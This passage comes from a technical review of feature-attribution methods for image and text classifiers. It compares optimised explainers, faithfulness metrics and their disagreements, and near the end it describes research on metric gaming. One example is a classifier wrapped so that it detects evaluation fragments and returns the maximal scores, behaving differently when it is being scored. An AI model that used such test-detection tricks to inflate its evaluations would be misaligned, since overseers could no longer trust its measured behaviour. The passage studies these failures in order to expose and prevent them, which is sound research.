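They rescaled every attribution by its best constant before scoring, so the gaps do not come from a difference in units. But they note that Square was expected to win because it optimises this score. When they used SHAP's perturbation for the test instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, so an explainer has the advantage when the test uses the same perturbation it does.

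They also ran a small study with people. Each image had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and the classifier relied on only one of the two. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half the classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity-optimal explanation, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with the gradient, where guessing would give 50%. This favours the optimised explanation, but the test suited it unusually well, because the perturbations used to optimise it removed the left or right half of the image, the same two halves participants had to choose between.

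This work defined explainers as the solutions of a metric three years before Zhou and Shah's did. Zhou and Shah suggested gradient descent for metrics that depend on an attribution's actual numbers, which their search can't handle, but the formula alone is enough to optimise infidelity. The matrix takes a lot of memory because it has one row and one column per feature, or 2.5 billion entries for a 224 × 224 image. To reduce this on ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues grouped pixels into 2 × 2 blocks. They used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate each optimal explanation.

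### Eight methods, with different neighbourhoods and losses

Infidelity compares changes in output. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, use a broader framework called local function approximation, which also allows an explainer to match gradients. It defines an explanation as

the h in G that minimises E[loss(f, h, x₀, ξ)] over random ξ from Z

Here f is the model, x₀ is the input, and G is a class of simple models, in practice linear ones. Z is the neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of the random changes ξ that turn x₀ into altered copies. The loss must average zero only when h matches f throughout the neighbourhood (up to a constant, for losses that compare gradients). Eight methods fit this definition:

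| Method | Altered copies | What h has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | The input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input multiplied by a random fraction between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The same, as the fraction approaches 1 | Gradients |
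| LIME | Random features switched off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP by regression) | Random features switched off, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One random feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

SmoothGrad shows why such equivalences hold. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the single gradient with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their mean, which SmoothGrad computes.

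The framework also explains why the gradient fails on the one-variable network that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which describes the network perfectly, but only close to 2. Integrated gradients instead describes the whole stretch from 0 to 2, where the average slope is 0.5.

Six popular methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, do not fit Han and colleagues' framework. LIME fits only with a qualification. The framework requires the explaining model to take the same inputs as the model it explains, but LIME may explain a model that takes continuous numbers with one whose inputs only record whether each feature is present or absent.

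"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" recommends choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is itself linear. For continuous inputs, SmoothGrad and the gradient pass this test, while LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If f(x) = 3x and x = 2, the gradient is 3 and occlusion gives 6. Failing this test is a weak reason to reject occlusion. Someone who asks how the output responds to a change in x needs the 3, but an insurance applicant who asks how much of her premium comes from a missed payment needs the 6.

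### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. An explanation may fit one neighbourhood well, but there is always another where its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, we find an input where the explanation has its worst loss and build a neighbourhood that contains it. The explanation is one of the simple models in G, so that loss is at least d(f, G).

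In the film review, the separate effects of the two adjectives add up to 0.78, but their joint effect is 0.45. No linear model can reproduce this difference of 0.33. The best one spreads it over the four combinations of keeping or deleting each adjective, with an error of 0.0825 on each. Occlusion has no error on single deletions, but it is off by 0.33 when both adjectives are deleted.

The theorem gives no information if f is linear, since d(f, G) is then zero. It also allows the second neighbourhood to be any distance from the original input, and it concerns the largest loss there, not the average. So it rules out an explanation that fits everywhere, but not one that fits every neighbourhood a particular user cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile unless we specify a neighbourhood, which is sound advice even though the theorem provides little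 information about how often reasonable neighbourhoods conflict.

Their experiments give better evidence of a conflict. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. Each group did best on the test that altered inputs the same way as its own objective.

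*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a model unless we assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This applies to optimised attributions as well, since a good fit to the chosen copies of an input guarantees nothing about other inputs. The paper suggests providing more than the explanation itself. The neighbourhood and the size of the remaining error would be natural additions, and LIME and SHAP can supply both.

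### Weighting several attributions together

Instead of choosing one heuristic or optimising every feature's value, we can optimise how much weight to give each of several existing attributions. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take k attributions of the same prediction, φ¹ to φᵏ, and form the weighted average

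φ = ω₁φ¹ + … + ωₖφᵏ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. They choose the weights separately for each prediction, to minimise infidelity, instability or the sum of the two. Instability here is the average squared change in the attribution when the input changes slightly. All three are quadratic functions of the weights, so standard software can find the global minimum.

Their first theorem shows that the mixture's score equals the weighted average of the individual scores, minus a term that measures how much the attributions disagree. Lower scores are better, so disagreement helps. The best mixture can't score worse than the best single attribution on the chosen metric, because giving one attribution all the weight is allowed. Their second theorem covers weights estimated from m random perturbations. With high probability, the gap between the resulting mixture's score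 and the best mixture's score is below a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Decker and colleagues used 50 perturbations to choose the weights and 200 new ones to score the results. On five ImageNet classifiers, they mixed seven attributions and measured infidelity:

| Attribution | DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | DeiT | SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.604 | 2.916 | 0.478 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
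| Plain average of all seven | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.377 |
| Infidelity-optimal mixture | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The optimal mixture reduces infidelity by 7–13% compared with the best single method, while plain averaging does not help. Testing on new perturbations is a fair check that the weights did not overfit to the first 50, though both sets came from the same distribution. The ResNet18 mixture kept its advantage when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average instead of a blurred copy.

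It did less well on ROAD, a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and estimates how far the model's confidence falls. On ResNet18, with a different set of seven attributions, the scores after removing 10, 20 and 30% of the pixels were (lower is better):

| Attribution | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | −3.09 | −4.86 | −6.31 |
| VarGrad | −2.37 | −4.69 | −6.79 |
| Infidelity-optimal mixture | −2.66 | −4.50 | −6.12 |
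| Stability-optimal mixture | −3.36 | −5.48 | −7.17 |

The mixture that minimises infidelity does worse than guided backpropagation on ROAD at every level, even though both infidelity and ROAD are supposed to measure faithfulness. The best results come from the mixture that minimises instability and does not directly account for faithfulness. The table shows, as Decker and colleagues say, that one of their mixtures always wins, but a user would have had to know which one to pick. Their default, which minimises infidelity and instability together, also beats all the single methods on ROAD.

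Stability can be a useful target here because the mixture has to consist of existing attributions. Without that restriction it would be useless because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, the most stable explanation possible gives the same values for every input. The restriction also leaves only seven numbers to estimate, so 50 perturbations can be enough. But a mixture cannot correct a mistake that all its components share, as Decker and colleagues acknowledge.

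The best weights varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and different methods worked best for different classifiers. A developer therefore can't learn the weights once and reuse them. FocusViT applies a similar idea to the layers of a single model.

### Optimised for one objective, scored on another

LIME and SHAP differ from metric-optimising explainers mostly in their objective. They minimise errors in predicting outputs, while the tables that compare them usually report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, or insertion and deletion, which depend only on how features are ranked. LIME had a lower Δ than beam search on Zhou and Shah's film reviews, but it was solving a different problem, so the gap does not show that it solved its own badly. The gap also includes whatever LIME lost by sampling only some of the copies.

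The choices behind the objective, such as LIME's σ, are still heuristic. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such choices and that researchers should report them. The word "heuristic" also fits Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation better than LIME, because they have no known objective of the kind Han and colleagues describe.

LIME and SHAP can also over-optimise. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not test the fitted model on copies held back from the fit, so LIME can overfit to a small number of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that users estimate an explanation's faithfulness from the fit on the sampled copies. If an evaluation table listed the fitted model's error on fresh copies next to Δ, readers could see whether a low-scoring explainer had failed at its own objective or had optimised a different one.

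## Does an explanation optimised for one metric do well on other tests?

Zhou and Shah evaluated the beam search on four tests that it did not optimise for. They scored its explanations on other removal metrics, added noise to the rankings, compared the attributions with human ratings of words, and checked whether the search could recover a rule they had planted in the training data.

### Other removal metrics

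Occlusion has the best possible score on two of the other metrics, the decision flip after one deletion and the deletion rank correlation. A third metric measures the share of a sentence's words that the tester must delete, starting with the top-ranked, before the decision flips. If the decision never flips, the share is 100%.

| Explainer | Decision flips after one deletion (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
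|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

The beam search needs the fewest deletions to flip a decision, about 4.8 words in a sentence of average length, against 5.3 for LIME. But this metric is too similar to Δ to be much of a test. Rankings score higher on both when their first few deletions bring the output down, and all seven rows of the table rank in the same order on both.

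The deletion rank correlation is less similar to Δ, and on this metric the search scores below LIME as well as occlusion. This does not prove the search overfitted, because a ranking can score well on one metric and badly on the other. In the earlier example "great superb funny", the ranking with the best Δ has a deletion rank correlation of −0.5 because it puts "funny" last, although deleting that word causes the largest fall. Occlusion has a correlation of 1 but a negative Δ, and no explainer could do well on both metrics in this example.

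### A metric that random rankings win

On the fourth metric, the insertion rank correlation, random rankings scored best (0.599), ahead of the gradient (0.521), the beam search (0.423) and LIME (0.342). To compute it, the tester adds the words to an empty text from least to most important. The score is the Spearman correlation between the step number and the model's output, so it is 1 if the output rises at every step.

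Zhou and Shah trace the odd result to words that count against the prediction. These belong at the bottom of the ranking, so the tester adds them first and the output falls before it rises. Suppose a made-up classifier starts at 0.50 and adds 0.30 for "superb" and 0.25 for "great", but subtracts 0.08 for "slow" and 0.20 for "dull":

| Words in the order added | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Correlation |
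|---|---|---|
| dull, slow, great, superb | 0.50, 0.30, 0.22, 0.47, 0.77 | 0.3 |
| great, dull, superb, slow | 0.50, 0.75, 0.55, 0.85, 0.77 | 0.8 |

The first row follows the correct ranking. The second ranks "slow" as the best evidence for a positive review and "great" as the worst, yet it scores much higher.

Leaving out the words with negative values does not solve the problem, because an explainer could subtract a constant from all its values until only the top word was non-negative. It would then get a perfect score whenever deleting that word lowered the output.

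*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports better results with a similar metric, which ranked genuine explainers above random attributions in about three quarters of comparisons. This version correlates the output with the attribution's values instead of the step number, and it leaves out the empty text. In the example above, it gives 0.85 for the correct attribution and 0.56 when the same four values are assigned in the absurd order. So the flaw depends on details of the calculation that a reader could easily miss.

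### Noise and human word ratings

LIME and SHAP average over many fragments of a sentence, so a word that happens to matter in only one odd fragment is less likely to distort their results than the search's.

To look for such accidents, Zhou and Shah added random noise with standard deviation s to every word's rank, re-sorted the words and recomputed the metrics. With s = 4, neighbouring words swap places 43% of the time, while words ten places apart swap 4% of the time. The beam search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' on comprehensiveness and on the share of words deleted before the prediction flipped, but they were still the best at s = 4.

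Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits to the model only slightly, if at all. This is fair for accidents that depend on the exact order of the words. But the noisy rankings are still scored with the same kind of deletions on the same classifier, so the test would not detect a word that has a large effect in many sentences with words deleted but hardly any in the complete sentence.

The comparison with people measured how well each explainer's attributions for the positive class correlated, within each sentence, with ratings from the SST dataset of how positive or negative each word is on its own. No explainer agreed very closely with the ratings, but LIME came first and the beam search second. The comparison assumes that the classifier relies mainly on words that express sentiment. This is reasonable for an accurate sentiment classifier, but the newsgroup classifier that relied on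 "Posting" was accurate too. The result is therefore better evidence that the explanations are plausible to people than that they are faithful to the classifier.

### Planting a rule in the data

To check an attribution against the truth, we need a model whose reasoning we already know. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, obtain one by changing the training data in two steps:

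1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, no classifier that uses only the original features can then have an expected accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the labels are coin tosses.
2. Add a feature that matches the new labels, such as a watermark on every photograph whose new label is positive.

If r is 0.5 and a classifier gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing that many correctly is below one in 10⁴⁰.

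The first step matters because a classifier may otherwise ignore the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already introduced a dataset and models for testing explainers, and found that some explainers were more likely than others to give too much importance to the wrong features. Zhou and colleagues object that a classifier trained on that kind of data could rely on the background alone, even when the object in front also predicts the label. They tested another dataset, in which the background perfectly predicted whether the photograph showed a dog or a bird. The classifier could recognise the class from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which an attribution should highlight.

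A classifier can also use the absence of a feature. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have one at the bottom, a classifier may predict "negative" because the top edge is empty. A heatmap that highlights the empty edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed.

They trained 100 classifiers to tell similar bird species apart, each with one planted alteration such as a watermark, a blur or a change in hue. In the 70% of runs with over 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five explainers achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for an even heatmap.

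Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a similar test for text. They add artificial words to copies of real examples and set each copy's label by a rule. In the simplest version, one word decides the label; in another, the order of two words does. The altered copies make the dataset 20% larger. To confirm that a classifier trained on this larger dataset uses the rule, they check that it gets almost every altered test example right and that a classifier trained on the original data does no better than chance on the same examples. In their experiments, classifiers trained with the altered copies always scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%.

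### What the beam search recovered

Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the film-review sentences and planted three kinds of rule. For a short addition, they put a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" at the beginning or end of the text. For a long addition, they put a sentence there, such as "Surely recommend it!" For a replacement, they changed common words according to the label, so that "a", "an" and "the" all became "the" in positive texts and "a" in negative ones. Replacements changed 27% of the words on average. They tested each kind of rule twice, first altering both classes and then only the positive class.

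Their main score is precision. If k words belong to the planted rule, precision is the share of those words among the k top-ranked words. On short additions, LIME, occlusion and the beam search all had a perfect precision of 1.00. The other rules separated them:

| Explainer | Sentence added, positive class only | Sentence added, both classes | Words replaced, positive class only | Words replaced, both classes |
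|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The beam search is clearly first in one column, ties for second in another, and comes third or fourth in the other two. Zhou and Shah describe these results as comparable or favourable to those of the other methods, which is fair, but the search is without the clear lead it had on Δ.

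How well the search does depends on whether deleting words undoes the planted rule. When only positive texts have an added sentence, deleting that sentence leaves the kind of ordinary text the classifier learned to label negative. The output drops, so a ranking that places the sentence's words highest scores well on comprehensiveness. It also scores well on sufficiency, because keeping only the sentence preserves the prediction.

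When both classes have an added sentence, deleting the positive one leaves a text with neither. The training data contained no such texts, so the classifier's output on them could be anything. To expose the rule, the tester would have to swap the positive sentence for a negative one, which deletion never does. Replacements have the same problem, because deleting "the" does not turn it into "a". LIME and occlusion also delete words, but their precision on added sentences falls by less when both classes change, by 0.12 and 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the beam search. Arbitrary outputs may distort the beam search's results more because it looks for the deletions with the largest effects.

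Even the best column is less clear than it looks. Zhou and Shah also report how much of the text, taken in ranked order, is needed to cover every planted word. The beam search needs 38%, LIME 32% and the gradient 30%, while a perfect ranking would need about 24%. So the search puts more of the planted sentence at the top but leaves at least one of its words further down. That may not be a mistake, because the planted words contain the classifier's evidence but the classifier may not use all of them. For example, it can recognise "I like this movie" from "like" alone, and a faithful attribution would then rank "I" low.

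All four checks use film-review sentences from one dataset, and apart from the retraining that planted rules require, they explain one model. Generalising from them is risky, because Bastings and colleagues found that a method's precision can depend heavily on the model. They tested the gradient, scored by its length as in Zhou and Shah's experiments, on nine combinations of dataset and rule. For BERT, a transformer language model, its precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine and never below 0.87. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, it was around 0.5 on six of the nine. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the opposite result, with perfect precision on single-word rules for the LSTM and between 0.29 and 0.59 for BERT. They trained each classifier only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The beam search might therefore rank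 much better or worse on another model.

### How far the metrics agree

Optimising one metric can only improve another if explanations that score well on the first also tend to score well on the second. Chan and colleagues give an example where they do not, comparing four explainers on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME is the best and occlusion the worst by the share of words deleted before the model's prediction flips, but occlusion is the best and LIME the worst by sufficiency.

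To decide which metrics to trust, they define diagnosticity as the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they compare the output of a real explainer with random numbers. They used 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The averages were:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
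|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words deleted before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Decision flip after one deletion | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric does badly because it usually gives both explanations a score of zero. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do best, which supports Zhou and Shah's choice of target. But about a quarter of the time, comprehensiveness still doesn't score the real explanation above the random one, and this is an easy test. A metric could distinguish LIME from random numbers every time and still be useless for choosing between LIME and an optimised explanation.

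The figures also vary between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, in the versions it set out to improve, and finds that different metrics rank explainers differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language, using edited models to establish which explanation is faithful. A similar approach for attributions would be a harder test than comparing them with random numbers.

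Metrics for image explanations agree no better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested several on a small convolutional network and 10,000 images. One was Samek and colleagues' score, which removes the most relevant pixels first. Another correlates each pixel's attribution with the fall in output when only that pixel changes. Across images, the correlation between these two scores ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Two versions of the same metric, one replacing removed pixels with a random colour and the other with the average colour, also gave somewhat different results, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

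Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranks explainers the same way on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. When the test removed the least relevant pixels first, an edge detector got one of the best scores. It finds outlines in the image without using the classifier, so optimising that score could produce a good edge detector instead of an explanation of the classifier. The experiment covers one network, and Tomsett and colleagues claim only that it shows metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

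*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) found similar problems on newer networks. It compared 13 explainers on eight image classifiers. One of its tests checks whether the brightest pixel of the heatmap lies inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 on three classifiers. But the boxes were so large that a random pixel would have scored about 0.6.

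Nishankar and colleagues then measured how much of the heatmap lies within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the input, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers. Both tests measure agreement with the object's position, so neither directly tests faithfulness. But they show that a small change in a metric can remove most of an explainer's lead.

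In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use. With so many metrics, a researcher can nearly always find one that favours a new explainer. Optimising a weighted sum of several metrics, as Zhou and Shah suggest for future work, would help only where the metrics don't conflict. They do conflict in "great superb funny", where any gain in the deletion rank correlation would worsen Δ.

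### Do better scores help people?

Most people who look at a heatmap want to use it, for example to catch a classifier's mistake. One way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps a person predict what the model will do, as the title of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) suggests.

Asking people which heatmap looks best is a poor test of an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. People also can't tell whether an unexpected heatmap comes from a bad explainer or a bad classifier. A useful study therefore has to measure how well people perform a task.

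*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people classify images, using ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the classifier. Overall, heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who worked with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well the human-AI teams performed.

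These results are evidence against using automatic scores to predict usefulness, but they may partly reflect the task. A perfectly faithful heatmap could show that the classifier relied on a dog's ears without helping anyone judge whether the breed was right. Heatmaps are better suited to showing which half of an image a classifier used. In a small study, Yeh and colleagues asked people to identify that half, and the optimised explanation helped them, though the study's design favoured the optimiser.

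Zhou and Shah did not test their explanations on people. A fairly simple study would be to plant a rule in a classifier, have one group of developers debug it with LIME and another with the beam search, and count how many in each group find the rule. The rule should be one that deletion alone doesn't undo, since otherwise the study would favour the beam search.

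## How can optimisation raise the score without improving the explanation?

Zhou and Shah found little sign that their beam search had exploited the classifier, but other optimised explanations have failed badly. An optimiser can arrange pixels into patterns that trigger the classifier. A developer can change the classifier so that it behaves differently when someone is scoring an explanation. And an explainer can encode the label in its choice of features, even if those features have nothing to do with the prediction.

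### Optimising insertion with no restrictions

Zhang and McMillan introduce Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025, revised 2026) and use it to find out what happens when an explainer optimises only the insertion score.

EQO doesn't train a network. For each image it optimises five masks, which keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. As in earlier mask methods, a mask can keep a pixel partly. For a mask α that should keep a share k of the P pixels, the loss is

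loss = −f(αx + (1 − α)R) + β × |(sum of α) − kP|

Here x is the image, R is the reference image, and f is the classifier's raw score for the predicted class, before it becomes a probability. The second term penalises a mask for keeping more or less than its share. With β = 0.1, keeping ten pixels too many costs as much as losing one point of raw score. The procedure is:

1. Optimise the 10% mask with 100 steps of gradient descent.
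2. Optimise the 30% mask in the same way, but don't let any pixel's value fall below its value in the 10% mask.
3. Do the same for the 50, 70 and 90% masks, so that each mask contains the one before.
4. Average the five masks to get the attribution. A pixel that all five masks keep gets a value of 1, one that first enters at 50% gets 0.6, and one that enters only at 90% gets 0.2.

The reference is a new random colour at every step, which stops the masks from relying on one background. Zhang and McMillan then scored the attributions with the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, which keep or replace whole pixels. They compared EQO with eleven standard explainers on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the results for ResNet50:

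| Explainer | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 |

EQO's insertion score beats that of the best standard explainer, a recent method based on Shapley values called FG-VCE, by 0.283. But EQO has the worst deletion score of all. Its top pixels are enough to produce the predicted class on an empty background, yet the classifier keeps predicting that class for longer when they are deleted than when any other explainer's top pixels are.

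EQO has by far the highest value of insertion minus deletion, the counterpart of Δ, so someone who looked only at that difference would miss its poor deletion score.

### Finding a hammerhead in a black image

Zhang and McMillan next ran EQO on a completely black image, once to explain each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the classifier did not already predict for it. They counted a run as a failure of the explainer if the classifier assigned the masked image to the requested class. The failure rate was 92.8% for AlexNet, 94.7% for VGG16, 97.1% for ResNet50, 97.9% for GoogLeNet, 99.5% for DeiT-Small (a vision transformer) and 100% for ConvNeXt.

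A black image contains no evidence for a hammerhead or any other object, so the evidence has to come from the mask. The reference in this test is zero after the classifier's preprocessing, which for ordinary ImageNet models means a medium grey. The mask controls how much black shows at each pixel, so the optimiser can produce a picture in shades between grey and black, and it produces one that the classifier labels as a hammerhead. Someone who read the mask as a heatmap would think that the classifier had found parts of a hammerhead in the image.

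On a real photograph, the optimiser can use the photograph's colours as well as real evidence for the predicted class. The black-image test therefore shows that EQO can create evidence that isn't in the image, but not how much this contributes to its insertion score on photographs.

### Does the score depend on the original features?

Zhang and McMillan studied real photographs by examining the classifier's internal features. They call it pathway rerouting when an altered image recovers the original output through features that did not support the original prediction. To test for this, they switch off the features that did support that prediction and check whether the insertion score persists.

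ResNet50's last block of feature layers has 2,048 channels, each of which responds to some kind of pattern. For every photograph, the test goes through these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered photograph, and set to zero the channel whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability the most.
2. Keep removing channels in this way until the probability has fallen to half its original value.
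3. With those channels still at zero, compute the insertion score again.
4. Divide the new score by the ordinary one. The result, ρ, is the share of the insertion score that survives.

On ResNet50, ρ was 82% for EQO and between 38% and 46% for most of the standard explainers. The gradient and integrated gradients had 35.0% and 33.5%, but their insertion scores were low to begin with. Multiplying EQO's average ρ by its average insertion score gives about 0.70, which is higher than any standard explainer's insertion score with every channel working.

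EQO's ρ was 79% on VGG16. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels from that network barely changed any explainer's score, so the standard explainers' scores fell because of which channels were removed.

A high ρ does not prove that the whole score comes from a different route. EQO maximises the class's raw score, so its masked images may contain much stronger evidence for the class than the original photograph. Some of that extra evidence could pass through channels that helped the original prediction a little but that the test left in place. A stricter version of the test makes this less likely. When Zhang and McMillan removed channels from VGG16 until only a quarter of the original probability was left, EQO still kept 73% of its score, compared with 21–28% for the other methods.

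They acknowledge other limits. Setting channels to zero can put the classifier in a state no real image would produce. When they replaced channels with average values instead, some ratios exceeded 1 and were hard to interpret. There is also no value of ρ above which an explanation counts as unfaithful, so the test can compare explainers but can't certify that one is faithful.

The test works much less well on DeiT-Small, a transformer. Here it removed image patches instead of channels, again the ones that most supported the original prediction. EQO kept 45.3% of its score, slightly less than two standard explainers, AttnLRP (46.7%) and SLOC (46.2%), so this result alone doesn't set EQO apart. The evidence of rerouting in DeiT-Small comes from the black-image test and from a comparison of internal activations, the numbers that the classifier's units produce as it processes an image.

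That comparison measures how far the activations on partly restored images are from those on the original photograph. EQO's activations are the furthest away by squared distance on all three main networks. But by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations, integrated gradients is further away than EQO on ResNet50 (0.485 against 0.592, where 1 means the same direction) and VGG16 (0.260 against 0.344). Integrated gradients restores scattered pixels, so the image looks little like the photograph and the classifier mostly fails to recognise it. Unusual activations are therefore a warning sign only when the insertion score is also high.

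### What ClipGrad prevents, and what it costs

Zhang and McMillan propose a remedy called ClipGrad, which restricts how EQO may change the mask. Gradient descent works backwards through the classifier's layers to calculate how the mask should change. At each layer, ClipGrad deletes any part of the gradient that would move an activation further from its value on the unaltered photograph. For example, if a unit's activation is 2 on the photograph and 2.5 on the masked image, ClipGrad blocks a change that would raise it to 2.6 but allows one that would lower it to 2.4.

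They call this strict version value matching. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the photograph. On ResNet50, the results were:

| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion | ρ | Black images that produced the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO alone | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with loose ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
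| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 0.457 | not reported |

Strict ClipGrad lowers EQO's insertion score by 0.259, which reduces its lead over FG-VCE from 0.283 to 0.024. The loose version keeps a lead of 0.060. On photographs of birds with VGG16, EQO with strict ClipGrad scores 0.724, below FG-VCE's 0.738. So EQO loses most of its gain from optimising insertion when it has to stay near the original activations. Some of the lost score may have been legitimate, because ClipGrad can also block a mask that identifies better evidence.

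The deletion score improves a lot even though neither version optimises it, which is good evidence that ClipGrad makes the rankings better. The black-image result is weaker evidence. In that test, the "original" activations are those of the black image, and ClipGrad keeps the classifier's activations close to them, so we would expect few hammerheads whether or not the explanations of real photographs are faithful.

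But the rule has to restrict activations in the right direction. A third version stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise freely. With VGG16, it produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images. Its ρ was an ordinary 42%, so the channel test alone would not have revealed this failure.

Nobody appears to have run either test on AHA, which ranks squares, or on Ra-NEM, which ranks single pixels as EQO does.

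### Changing the classifier and leaving the explanation alone

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues instead raised the scores by altering the classifier, without changing the explanations.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the classifier's output on fragments of text, and fragments are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a second language model, the case detector, to tell whether a text was an original review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words missing. For fragments, it also had to identify the predicted label, so with two labels there were five cases. They then wrapped the classifier in a simple program:

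- If the text is an original review, return the classifier's usual output.
- If it consists of highlighted words for some label, give that label a probability of 1.
- If it is a review without its highlighted words, give the label a probability of 0.

Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is the output on the highlighted words minus the output on the rest. The program makes the output 1 on the highlighted words and 0 on the rest, so the difference is 1, the highest possible value. In practice the scores are a little lower because the case detector makes mistakes.

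On long film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted, the scores changed as follows (Δ is for this single cut-off):

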